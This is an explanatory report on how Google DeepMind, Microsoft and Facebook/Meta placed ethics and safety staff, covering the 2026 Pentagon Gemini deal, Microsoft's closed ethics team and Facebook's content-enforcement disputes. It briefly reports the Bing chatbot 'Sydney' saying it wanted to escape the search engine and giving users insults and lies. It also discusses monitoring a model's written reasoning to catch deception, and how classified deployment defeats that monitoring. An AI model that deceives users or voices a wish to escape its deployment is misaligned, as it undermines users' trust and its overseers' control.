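In 2020, Google's ethics researchers had their own managers, and the legal, policy and press staff who reviewed their work were in other departments. This separation gave the researchers limited protection, since Dean took the company's side against Gebru, but it made the two sides argue in writing, and Reuters could later read some of the correspondence. In Global Affairs, the researchers' own manager could discourage an awkward study before anyone had drafted it, without an exchange of 100 emails that a reporter could find.

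## Military contracts and Google's AI Principles

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The AI Responsibility team and the technical safety researchers were still in DeepMind, and Hassabis still ran the lab. If being in the lab protects safety and ethics staff from the parent company's commercial decisions, that protection should have been visible in this case.

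The test is imperfect because signing a contract is a different decision from releasing a model, and it is unclear whether the AI Responsibility team or the Responsibility and Safety Council ever assessed the contract. The fullest account comes from Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind who spent months trying to stop the deal and resigned over it.

### The exclusion of 2018

Google wrote its AI Principles after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance. Employees signed an open letter, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, as Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* recounts.

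The new principles listed "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. The rule cost Google potential revenue. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), the company dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that same year. An exclusion like this makes a reviewer's job easier because she only has to show that a project is a weapon, not that its harm would outweigh the revenue.

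DeepMind had its own limits on military use, which Google accepted when it bought the lab. In 2018, DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill people without a human decision. Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed the pledge as individuals, but nobody outside the company could enforce it.

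### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, so the parent company did not simply impose it on the lab.

Hassabis has defended working with the military by arguing that Google needs to work with governments for democratic values to prevail. Google has apparently replaced the exclusions with a test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Hassabis later assured staff that the principles hadn't changed. Turner thinks this is plainly false, and that a principle is only worth having if it binds people before they know what they will be offered. He is right that an exclusion works differently from a test that weighs benefits against harms, whatever one thinks of military AI.

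The revision also weakened the position of DeepMind staff who reviewed projects against the principles. In 2024, a reviewer who objected to a weapons contract could cite a sentence that forbade it. A year later, the same reviewer, with the same job and manager, had to win an argument about whether the contract's benefits outweighed its harms.

### What the Pentagon may do with Gemini

Outsiders know the terms of the 2026 agreement only from press reports. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* relays an account by The Information, a technology news site. The agreement reportedly bars the Pentagon from using the technology for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no "right to control or veto" the government's decisions about its use.

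The second term undoes much of the first, because without a veto Google cannot decide how much human oversight is "appropriate". Turner adds that the restrictions use the words "should not", which he reads as a statement of intent with no binding force. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called them "meaningless weasel words", Nolan reported.

Requiring uses to be lawful also gives limited protection. Surveillance laws predate AI that can search millions of people's records and guess their political views, so much of this profiling is probably legal.

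Google may also be unable to see what the Pentagon does with Gemini. Managers reassured staff that the military would get only "API access", meaning it would send requests to the model without holding a copy it could alter. Google can usually scan such requests for misuse, but Turner guesses that Gemini will run on servers in the military's own data centres, which have no connection back to Google. He has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but classified networks must be isolated from commercial ones.

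That isolation affects safety work. One of the best ways to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its written reasoning, and the Frontier Safety Framework discusses this kind of monitoring. Evaluators at Google, whichever department they worked in, would have no access to the model's behaviour in a classified data centre, so the military would need its own trained people to monitor it.

### The price of refusing

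OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to terms similar to Google's, and Google could argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks (Fortune, 2026). Google said it was "proud" to support national security.

There are better arguments for the deal than that rivals have made similar ones. Armed forces have legitimate uses for AI, such as missile defence, and many people would rather have an elected government than a technology company decide what the army may do. Refusing might also have changed little, since the Pentagon could turn to xAI, as Turner concedes. But, as with rivals' weaker safeguards, if every supplier reasons this way, none will refuse.

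Turner replies that Google could have supplied its AI only for uses it approved of, but he accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected those terms. In January, the Pentagon had given all its AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use". Google probably had to choose between signing and walking away.

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its existing contract. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using its models. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth at first claimed that contractors had to give up Anthropic's model Claude even in their civilian work. He backed down, but by then businesses had reason to wonder whether the government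 would punish them for being Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic sued, and according to Turner a judge described the designation as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning unlawful punishment for speech. By early May the company had met White House officials to look for a compromise, partly because the government was interested in its new model, Mythos. By refusing, Anthropic lost government business and went through months of uncertainty, but it was still strong enough in June to hire a Nobel laureate from DeepMind. Google would have risked different things by refusing. It is much larger and less dependent on any one product, but it holds many government contracts and faces antitrust cases.

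### Turner's campaign

Turner initially wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He began in January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed two people, and turned to the military deal when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

| 2026 | Whom he approached | What he wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud | An end to the immigration contracts | No reply |
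| Late February | Colleagues in DeepMind and Google Research | Signatures on a petition asking Dean to act | About 250 in a day or two |
| March | Google's lawyers | A court filing in support of Anthropic | Google filed nothing, though Microsoft did |
| 17 March | Dean | That he lead a new body to review contracts | Dean did not take up the idea |
| 1 April | Hassabis | Consideration of a 25-page proposal | Hassabis told him to have two senior DeepMind policy staff evaluate it |
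| April | The policy staff | An assessment before Google signed | None |

The proposal combined contract language with a seven-person review body, which would include two people from Google Cloud and could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Google could overrule the body, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI employees. Turner wrote the proposal in his own time and had experts in military and surveillance law check it.

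The policy staff sent Turner to their subordinates, who liked his proposal but told him he wouldn't get an answer for months. When he pressed for a decision, the senior staff did not reply. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason. Still, the proposal stalled inside the lab after its chief executive had asked for an evaluation.

Throughout March, senior managers had assured him that Google would never accept such terms. Either they misjudged Pichai or nobody had told them how the talks were going. Both explanations suggest that even senior people at DeepMind poorly understood what their parent company was about to do.

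Staff had more effect on the customer than on Google. In March, Dean and 18 people from DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company, which might back out as it had in 2018. Those doubts either faded or were not strong enough to change the outcome.

Turner took part in the events he describes, and he keeps the details of his lunch with Dean private. He infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean could have made the threat without getting stronger terms. Dean left Google in August, though no public evidence connects his departure to the contract.

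### The letter and the resignations

More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Nolan counted more than 580 signatures and wrote that the letter came after the deal, but Turner, who signed it, says it circulated the weekend before. The press reported the agreement on 27 April. Turner says Google never announced it internally, and heard about it late at night in a chat group.

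Kent Walker, Google's president of Global Affairs, defended the contract the next day, according to Miller (2026) in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. Google did not reverse its decision. The Project Maven protest had worked in 2018, but more than 3,000 employees had signed that letter, several times as many as in 2026. This time Google could also point to rivals that had accepted similar terms.

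Few people left over the deal at first. Turner resigned in June, after more than two years at DeepMind, and knew of only one other person who had resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security. Mayrhofer's farewell letter was titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", TechRadar reported. In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she had been working on AI for electricity grids when she learned of the contracts.

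Liguori also revealed that DeepMind's employment contracts barred staff for life from criticising the company. Google has since told employees that it won't enforce the clause against people who have left, and has removed it from new recruits' contracts, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Existing staff want it removed from their contracts too. An evaluator who is considering describing a suppressed finding after she leaves has good reason to want that protection in writing.

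### The union

On 5 May, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's London staff. CWU members at the lab had backed the request with a 98% vote. The company told Fortune (2026) that employees in general had not voted. The workers wanted Google to restore its commitment on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that some considered "research strikes", in which they would hold back work likely to improve Gemini.

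Google rejected voluntary union recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters reported that if such talks fail, a union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to force recognition.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that, as of 1 December, about 1,200 London employees were due to vote soon on union recognition. The argument had moved on to what a recognised union could negotiate. DeepMind says bargaining covers matters such as hours and holiday pay, not which contracts the company accepts. If that is correct, the staff could win the ballot and still have no formal say over military work. They could still threaten to strike, which would give them more leverage at a lab whose researchers are hard to replace.

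### What a place in the lab secured

Because he worked at DeepMind, Turner could gather 250 signatures almost overnight and send a message to a chief executive who answered it. But he did not get an assessment of his proposal, advance notice of the deal or any binding terms.

The written exclusion of 2018 achieved more. It had led Google to give up a $10 billion bid, and it worked without anyone having to persuade Pichai again. Google may still follow part of it in practice, since it also stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently after an ethics review. Reviewers can still recognise an obvious weapons project, but the Gemini agreement names no particular use, so they have much less to object to.

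Separation from a parent company would not have been enough either. Anthropic's leaders could keep their limits because they set them and also decided whether to accept the contract. OpenAI's leaders were equally free to refuse, but they signed within days of the ultimatum to Anthropic. They claimed to have protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the contract's wording.

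The planned transfer in September did not remove any power over military contracts that the AI Responsibility team is known to have had. But a tester who thinks Gemini is unsafe for a classified network would now have to contradict the president of their own department, who defended the agreement.

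## Microsoft's ethics team and the release of its chatbot

The Google staff who objected to the 2026 transfer wanted to stay close to the people who build the models. Microsoft had an AI ethics team that worked closely with its product designers, and closed it in March 2023 while racing to sell tools based on OpenAI's models. The fullest account, Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, draws on current and former employees and a recording of a meeting. It includes what a manager told the affected staff, whereas after most reorganisations outsiders have only the company's official reasons.

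### Designers and rule-writers

The Ethics and Society team was part of Microsoft's AI organisation. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. The team helped product teams work out how a feature might hurt people early enough to redesign it, and invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help them do this. More recently, the team had been looking for risks in the OpenAI technology that Microsoft was adding to its products.

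The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft kept, writes the company's rules and principles for AI. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them. For example, the designer of an image generator can't tell from a principle such as fairness whether users should be able to type in a living artist's name. The ethics team showed colleagues how to apply the principles, and wrote rules where none existed.

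### The meeting after the cuts

In October 2022, Microsoft cut the ethics team to about seven people in a reorganisation and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, told the team that there was "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said much of the team would move because of that pressure.

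One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the harm the company had done to society. He replied that he probably wouldn't, because the pressures were still the same. He denied that the team was going away, saying it was "evolving" and that more of its work would happen inside the product teams.

The plan was defensible because seven people, or even 30, can't follow every product at a company of Microsoft's size. But it also put the ethicists under managers who had launch dates to meet. It is unclear how many of the people who moved kept doing ethics work.

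On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time, so general cost-cutting may explain the closure. It explains the October 2022 cuts less well, because Montgomery gave a different reason on the recording. However, he was relaying his superiors' wishes, and he did not say that Scott or Nadella had asked him to shrink the team. They may have asked only for speed and left him to decide how to achieve it.

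Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. The salaries of 30 people are trivial compared with that revenue, so a delay of a few months would have mattered much more to the company.

### A warning about artists

In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. Team members had tested the tool by typing an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography. They found the results almost impossible to tell apart from the artist's own work.

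The memo presented this mainly as a business risk. Artists would complain, the public would side with them, and Microsoft's brand would suffer. The team also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. The team thought this was ethically suspect if the image copied someone else's work.

The team recommended several remedies, including blocking the names of living artists and building a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made smaller changes than the team had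 proposed. Microsoft did not identify its changes in the reply that Platformer reported.

The team had enough access to find the problem, and it explained the problem in writing in terms an executive would understand. The warning seems to have failed only when someone weighed it against the launch. Blocking artists' names would probably have been easy, but it would have removed something users enjoyed. The team could recommend the block, but the accounts of its work don't mention any power to insist on it.

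In February 2023, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, accusing it of improperly using more than 12 million images to train its system. The memo had also expressed doubt that many artists had agreed to such use. The lawsuit shows that the memo identified a real dispute, but not that Microsoft broke the law or that the memo's remedies would have worked.

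Bing Image Creator now also uses one of Microsoft's own models, MAI-Image-2. In a case study in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the developers name violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks, and do not list the imitation of artists. After testing the previous version, MAI-Image-1, they made the child safety filter so sensitive that it also blocked some harmless pictures. Safety staff can evidently win some arguments at Microsoft, at least over a harm that nobody would defend.

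### Sydney

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Within days, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. The two-hour conversation left Roose "deeply unsettled", Mollman (2023) reported. Other users received insults, lies and sulky replies, according to Business Today (2023).

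Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public. The chatbot was open only to a limited set of users, and Microsoft cut conversations to five turns because problems tended to start in long ones. Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) reported that Microsoft brought the chatbot to phones less than a week after these fixes. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, since the preview began, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). The first public users of GPT-4 in Bing therefore didn't know which model they were testing.

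Business Today, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. The lab wanted more caution than the company using its model, although Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and customer rather than its parent. The two companies also competed for users, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want a slower release.

Microsoft's safety staff had an access problem that evaluators inside a lab don't have. Only a few teams at Microsoft could examine the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to the same Journal report, carried by Lokmat Times. It is unknown whether Ethics and Society was one of them. If it wasn't, its members could test the chatbot's answers but would have had to ask OpenAI why it gave them.

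Microsoft closed the team a month after releasing the chatbot, so the closure can't have caused the chatbot's behaviour. The October cuts could have contributed, but none of these accounts establishes that the team reviewed the chatbot or would have caught the problem. Microsoft had also already tried the chatbot on the public in India, which was a simpler way to learn of the problem.

### The test in India

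Users in India complained about the chatbot's behaviour in November 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. By then Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they had set up in 2021, according to a document Microsoft wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The board was supposed to review models that reached certain levels of ability before their first release or use in a product. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed.

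Later accounts suggest that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users without the board's approval. The company's position changed as more became public:

| Date | What became public | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The complaints from India | It had tested chat features there since late 2020, "based on earlier models" |
| June 2024 | A former OpenAI researcher's claim that the board had not approved the test | It denied the claim |
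| April 2026 | A New Yorker investigation, which found that the test bypassed the board | It had by then confirmed that the test used GPT-4 |

Semafor, which reported the first statement, criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian tests earlier. The statement may have been true of the tests that began in 2020 but misleading about those in 2022.

The former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. His evidence was second-hand. According to a New York Times story in the NZ Herald, some colleagues believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, and someone told him that the board had not approved it. This was his only specific complaint in that story, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* treated it cautiously because Microsoft had denied it. The New Yorker's reporters had more evidence, from over 100 interviews and a set of internal documents.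 They also found that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

The board's written powers were of little use here because a review board can stop only the releases that someone brings to it. Microsoft controlled Bing and could start a test on its own. It would have been harder to bypass a technical lock, such as one that prevented Microsoft's servers from running a new model until the board had entered its approval.

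OpenAI's directors also lacked reliable information about the joint board's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell them about the Indian test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about the company. In the winter of 2022 he told them that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors would not have had to rely on Altman's account if the joint board had sent them its decisions in writing.

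### More people and more reviews

Microsoft told its critics in 2023 that it had spread responsibility more widely. It said it had spent six years adding people to its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. In *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) was not reassured by this answer.

Staffing figures support part of Microsoft's answer. *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* (Nguyen, 2024) reports that the company's responsible AI staff grew from 350 to over 400 in the second half of 2023. That increase was larger than the ethics team had ever been. However, Microsoft said only that more than half of the group worked on responsible AI full-time, and some of the additions were existing employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team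 From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, converted the figure into about 300 full-time posts and compared them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees, arriving at a share of 4% at most. The percentage is a rough guess, and no one has established what it should be. Headcount is also a poor measure of whether staff can change a product, which the ethics team specialised in doing.

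Microsoft now has a Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter and includes vice-presidents from all parts of the business. Brad Smith, the company's president, leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and one of the two executives whose pressure Montgomery described in 2022. A chief technology officer who wants products out quickly has an obvious conflict of interest in that role, but he can order engineers to make a change, which the ethics team could not do.

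"Champions" in the product groups work below the council and help colleagues follow the rules. This resembles the arrangement Montgomery promised, with a company-wide structure added. Responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of Microsoft's board of directors.

Microsoft employees who want to release a generative AI product answer a short set of factual questions, and software then assigns the relevant requirements. Between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly 2,500 products and features went through this process. Microsoft gives a closer review, called Sensitive Uses, to projects that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It completed more than 450 of these reviews in the same year.

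One case study in Microsoft's report concerns Copilot Health, a chatbot that answers medical questions. The reviewers and developers worried that it would rely on poor sources or answer before it knew enough about the patient. The developers made it favour credible sources and ask follow-up questions, then released it only to selected adults in the United States. Ethics and Society used to do this kind of practical design work, and Microsoft now requires it for such products. But every case study in this part of the report ends with a product reaching customers, so readers can't tell from them whether a reviewer could have stopped a release.

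### Interviews with ethics staff

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines what stands in the way of ethics staff at technology companies. It is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom did or had done such work, and about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars. The paper does not name the companies, which may have included Microsoft. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of secrecy agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

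Interviews are a good way to learn how a warning gets lost, because people can describe each step, but they can't show how often it happens. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, while secrecy agreements may have kept those with the worst stories from talking, so the sample could be biased in either direction. The researchers had no matched group of companies that organised the work differently, and they could not check most accounts against internal records.

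Launch schedules caused the most direct conflict. Interviewees found product teams friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and the teams often asked for an ethics review only after training the model. By then any serious change threatened the launch date. Reviews at the design stage went better. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias.

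Performance metrics made the conflict worse. Companies judged product teams on numbers such as revenue and monthly users, so ethics staff had to quantify harm too. An intern whom the researchers call James had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Requiring such proof gives less weight to harms that don't cost the company money, which may explain why Microsoft's ethicists wrote about brand damage when they were worried about artists. Engineers also asked what fairness score they had to reach, and whether 80 or 85% would be enough. Jen Gennai reportedly gave her reviewers at Google the same figures before the Bard launch.

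The finding on reorganisations is the most relevant to Google's transfer but has the least evidence behind it. Several interviewees mentioned frequent reorganisations, and James had three bosses in three months, which kept him from learning what earlier staff had tried. Ali and colleagues partly inferred the wider damage, which is that staff lose the relationships they depend on. The inference is reasonable because most of the interviewees had no authority to demand changes and got things done through colleagues who knew and trusted them. By the same reasoning, Google's weapons testers should lose less in a move than its researchers who study chatbot users, because the testers' work has a formal place in the release process.

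A few interviewees worked under formal rules, with mandatory assessments that sent sensitive projects to a committee, and they mostly liked these rules. Elsewhere, raising a concern was a personal risk. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch without the seniority or legal protection to do it safely. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru. Microsoft has recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. That should help an employee who reports a serious breach, but it is less useful to an employee whose colleagues stop telling her their plans after she delays a launch.

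## Facebook and Meta: content rules under the lobbying department

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has for years kept the staff who write its rules on what users may post in the same organisation as its lobbyists. The staff who interpret those rules decide whether a post, page or politician has broken them. This arrangement is the closest precedent outside Google for the plan to put AI evaluators in Global Affairs.

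Monika Bickert ran content policy, and Joel Kaplan, a former Republican political operative, ran public policy, which handled relations with governments. One employee wrote that the two teams shared "a common root" in the management chain, and that content policy staff felt pressure to make recommendations that suited policymakers.

In May 2020, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, argued that the shared management made it very hard for staff to make decisions on principle, because the company also measured them on keeping powerful politicians from regulating or investigating it. He added that outside the United States, Facebook generally recruited its local policy heads from the ruling party.

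### The memo of December 2020

Both complaints appear in *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo that a data scientist wrote when leaving Facebook in December 2020. It describes public policy and communications staff giving their views on individual enforcement decisions, new rules and the algorithms that rank posts. They often blocked changes that could hurt powerful politicians.

Facebook paid outside fact-checkers to rate posts, and it penalized publishers with several "false" ratings as "repeat offenders." In early 2020, public policy staff challenged some of these designations, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers. In one request, staff warned that the publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had already complained publicly about bias.

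The memo also describes an exception for the anti-abortion page Live Action, which posted a video in 2019 claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. Health Feedback, a fact-checking group, rated the claim false. Live Action objected, and Republican senators complained to Facebook. The company then filed a complaint about the fact-checkers with their professional network and declared the video ineligible for fact-checking, relying on a draft rule that it never formally released. The network upheld the rating but said the fact-checkers should have disclosed their links to advocacy groups. Live Action kept posting the same claim.

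The memo is weak evidence of partisan bias, because the data scientist was a critic who chose the examples and the memo does not compare how often conservative and liberal publishers broke the rules. If conservative publishers received most of the penalties, they would also file most of the appeals. The memo is much better evidence of who intervened and why, because it quotes the requests.

Employees other than lobbyists also had reasons to intervene. In May 2020, scientists in Facebook's fact-checking programme gave the conservative media group PragerU its second "false" rating that month, for a video on climate change. An employee asked for another look, citing "partner sensitivity" and the group's spending on advertisements, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook’s Preferential Treatment Of US Conservatives Puts Its Fact-Checking Program In Danger*. Facebook left the "false" labels on the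 posts but removed the strikes from its internal record without telling the fact-checkers. Meanwhile, PragerU raised $21,637 from followers by complaining of censorship.

Facebook replied that it deferred to fact-checkers on ratings but was responsible for managing penalties. It could therefore leave an independent fact-checker's rating in place and cancel the penalty.

### One decision, step by step

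The clearest example of a lobbyist intervening in enforcement is the case of T. Raja Singh, a state lawmaker in India from Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The Wall Street Journal revealed the case in August 2020, and other outlets repeated its findings.

1. Facebook employees who monitor dangerous behaviour flagged Singh for breaking the hate speech rules. He had said that Rohingya Muslim immigrants should be shot, and had threatened to raze mosques, The News International's *Business considerations* recounted.
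2. Ankhi Das, Facebook's head of public policy in India, opposed applying the rules to him. Her job included lobbying the Indian government. She also oversaw a team that decided what content to allow, a former employee said in The Quint's *Facebook Let BJP Leaders Get Away With Posting Hate Speech*.
3. Das told staff that punishing politicians from Modi's party would damage the company's business prospects in India, its biggest market by number of users, as The Wire reported.
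4. Singh kept his account. Employees discussed for six months whether to name him a "dangerous individual", without settling the matter.
5. Facebook deleted some of his posts only after the Journal asked about them, according to Fortune (2020). It banned him in September, about three weeks after the story came out.

A Facebook spokesman acknowledged that Das had raised concerns about the political fallout, but said her opposition wasn't the only factor. Ajit Mohan, the company's head in India, later denied that she had vetoed action (Scroll.in, *Facebook India head rejects report of executive not taking action against BJP*, 2021). Both statements may be true, because an influential executive can delay a decision for months without formally vetoing it.

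The most useful evidence here is the company's own reply, in which it confirmed that a lobbyist brought up political consequences while it was deciding whether someone had broken the rules. Facebook's monitoring staff had enough access to find the problem, and their finding reached Das. The change was in how much weight the finding carried against the company's interests in India.

### Testimony from former staff

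Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked on fake accounts, gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee in October 2021. She had found a network of fake accounts that supported the president of Honduras. Facebook took nine months to start investigating and almost a year to remove the network. Zhang briefed Guy Rosen, the vice-president of integrity, in person. She said everyone agreed that the situation was terrible but disagreed about how much priority it deserved.

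She also noticed that fake accounts were often easier to remove when they had no direct tie to a politician. In the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), she blamed a conflict of interest, because the people who decided on rules and enforcement also had to maintain good relations with politicians. She compared Facebook with newspapers, which are supposed to keep editors apart from the business side. In the case of Honduras, however, she guessed that the delay was mainly due to the staff time a takedown would need, with politics perhaps playing a part.

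Yaël Eisenstat, who had led Facebook's work on the integrity of election ads, told BuzzFeed News that Kaplan's team in Washington had tried to unduly influence her team's decisions. BuzzFeed News later spoke to 14 current and former employees for an investigation that described policy staff obstructing moderation decisions and product launches.

That investigation also suggests that the lobbying department was only part of the problem. When Facebook banned the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones in 2019, its specialists had recommended that the ban also cover other people's posts supporting him. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg personally rejected that part, according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg personally intervened to soften Alex Jones' Facebook ban* (2021). Separating content policy from public policy would not have prevented this, since Zuckerberg was in charge of both.

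### How cross-check protected prominent accounts

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, about a programme called cross-check. The programme gave prominent users' posts extra reviews before Facebook removed them. The company then asked the Oversight Board, which it funds but which operates independently, for advice on the programme.

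The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, found that the company had designed the programme mainly around its business concerns. Facebook did have a real problem with enforcement mistakes. It was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Wrongly deleting a post by a journalist in a war zone could keep important news from the public.

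A listed user's post stayed online while it went through up to five reviews, and the process ended as soon as any reviewer cleared it. Software or an ordinary moderator did the first review, a regional team did the second, and specialists who could make exceptions did the third. In the fourth, the specialists consulted public policy, communications and legal staff. The most sensitive cases then went to the company's senior leadership.

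These reviews took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. Meta said that reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the posts, depending on the period. When they cleared 30%, the other 70% had broken the rules but stayed up during the days when posts get most of their views. In the best-known case, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of someone without their consent. The images were viewed 56 million times before Facebook removed them, according to an internal review. Meta told the Board that it would normally have disabled the account, but it only deleted the content. Meta later signed a commercial deal with Neymar.

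The protection also favored lucrative markets. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts that received this review. Meta had a team to ensure that eligible government officials were on the list, but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. It judged a user's importance partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with the complaint if Facebook made a mistake.

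Little of this proves that lobbyists corrupted individual decisions. Meta blamed the delay in Neymar's case on a backlog, and many listed users were advertisers, celebrities or other business partners with no political role. The Board could not check who benefited because Meta refused to give it the list of names. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions. Cross-check is good evidence that Meta weighed commercial and political trouble against its rules, but it is weaker evidence than the Singh case about the effect of a shared reporting line.

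### What the Board advised and what Meta accepted

The Board made 32 recommendations, several of them about reporting lines. Meta said it would carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, study one and reject five. Unlike the Board's rulings on individual posts, its recommendations do not bind the company.

| The Board's advice | Meta's answer | What Meta offered |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who review posts that matter for human rights should not report to public policy or government relations teams | In part | Better "guardrails" against bias, with public policy staff still consulted |
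| Specialist teams independent of public policy should decide whose accounts go on the list | In part | Global Operations, which has a separate reporting line, already managed the lists, but legal and partnership staff judged three of the six categories |
| At least two teams with separate reporting lines should approve automatic exemptions from the rules | In full | Clearer criteria and a yearly count of exempt accounts |

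The Board had asked Meta to change who managed the reviewers. In its first and most important answer, Meta promised to refine its procedures. It did not commit to moving anyone out of the policy department or to keeping public policy staff out of difficult cases.

On the lists, Meta defended the separate reporting line of Global Operations as a protection against political influence, in effect accepting the Board's reasoning. It also pointed out that "all teams ultimately ladder up to the same leadership". That is true of any company, and it limits what internal separation can achieve, because the chief executive can still agree with a lobbyist even if a separate reporting line keeps the lobbyist from setting reviewers' pay.

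### Meta's defence

Meta argued that its reviewers needed the political and regional knowledge of its public policy staff. A moderator in California may not know that a phrase used as a joke in one country can be a threat in another, or that an election has made a slogan dangerous. Facebook (2021) described bringing product, policy and operations staff together during elections and large protests to judge such posts quickly. Meta told the Board that public policy was one of many teams it consulted, and that no single team's views determined the outcome.

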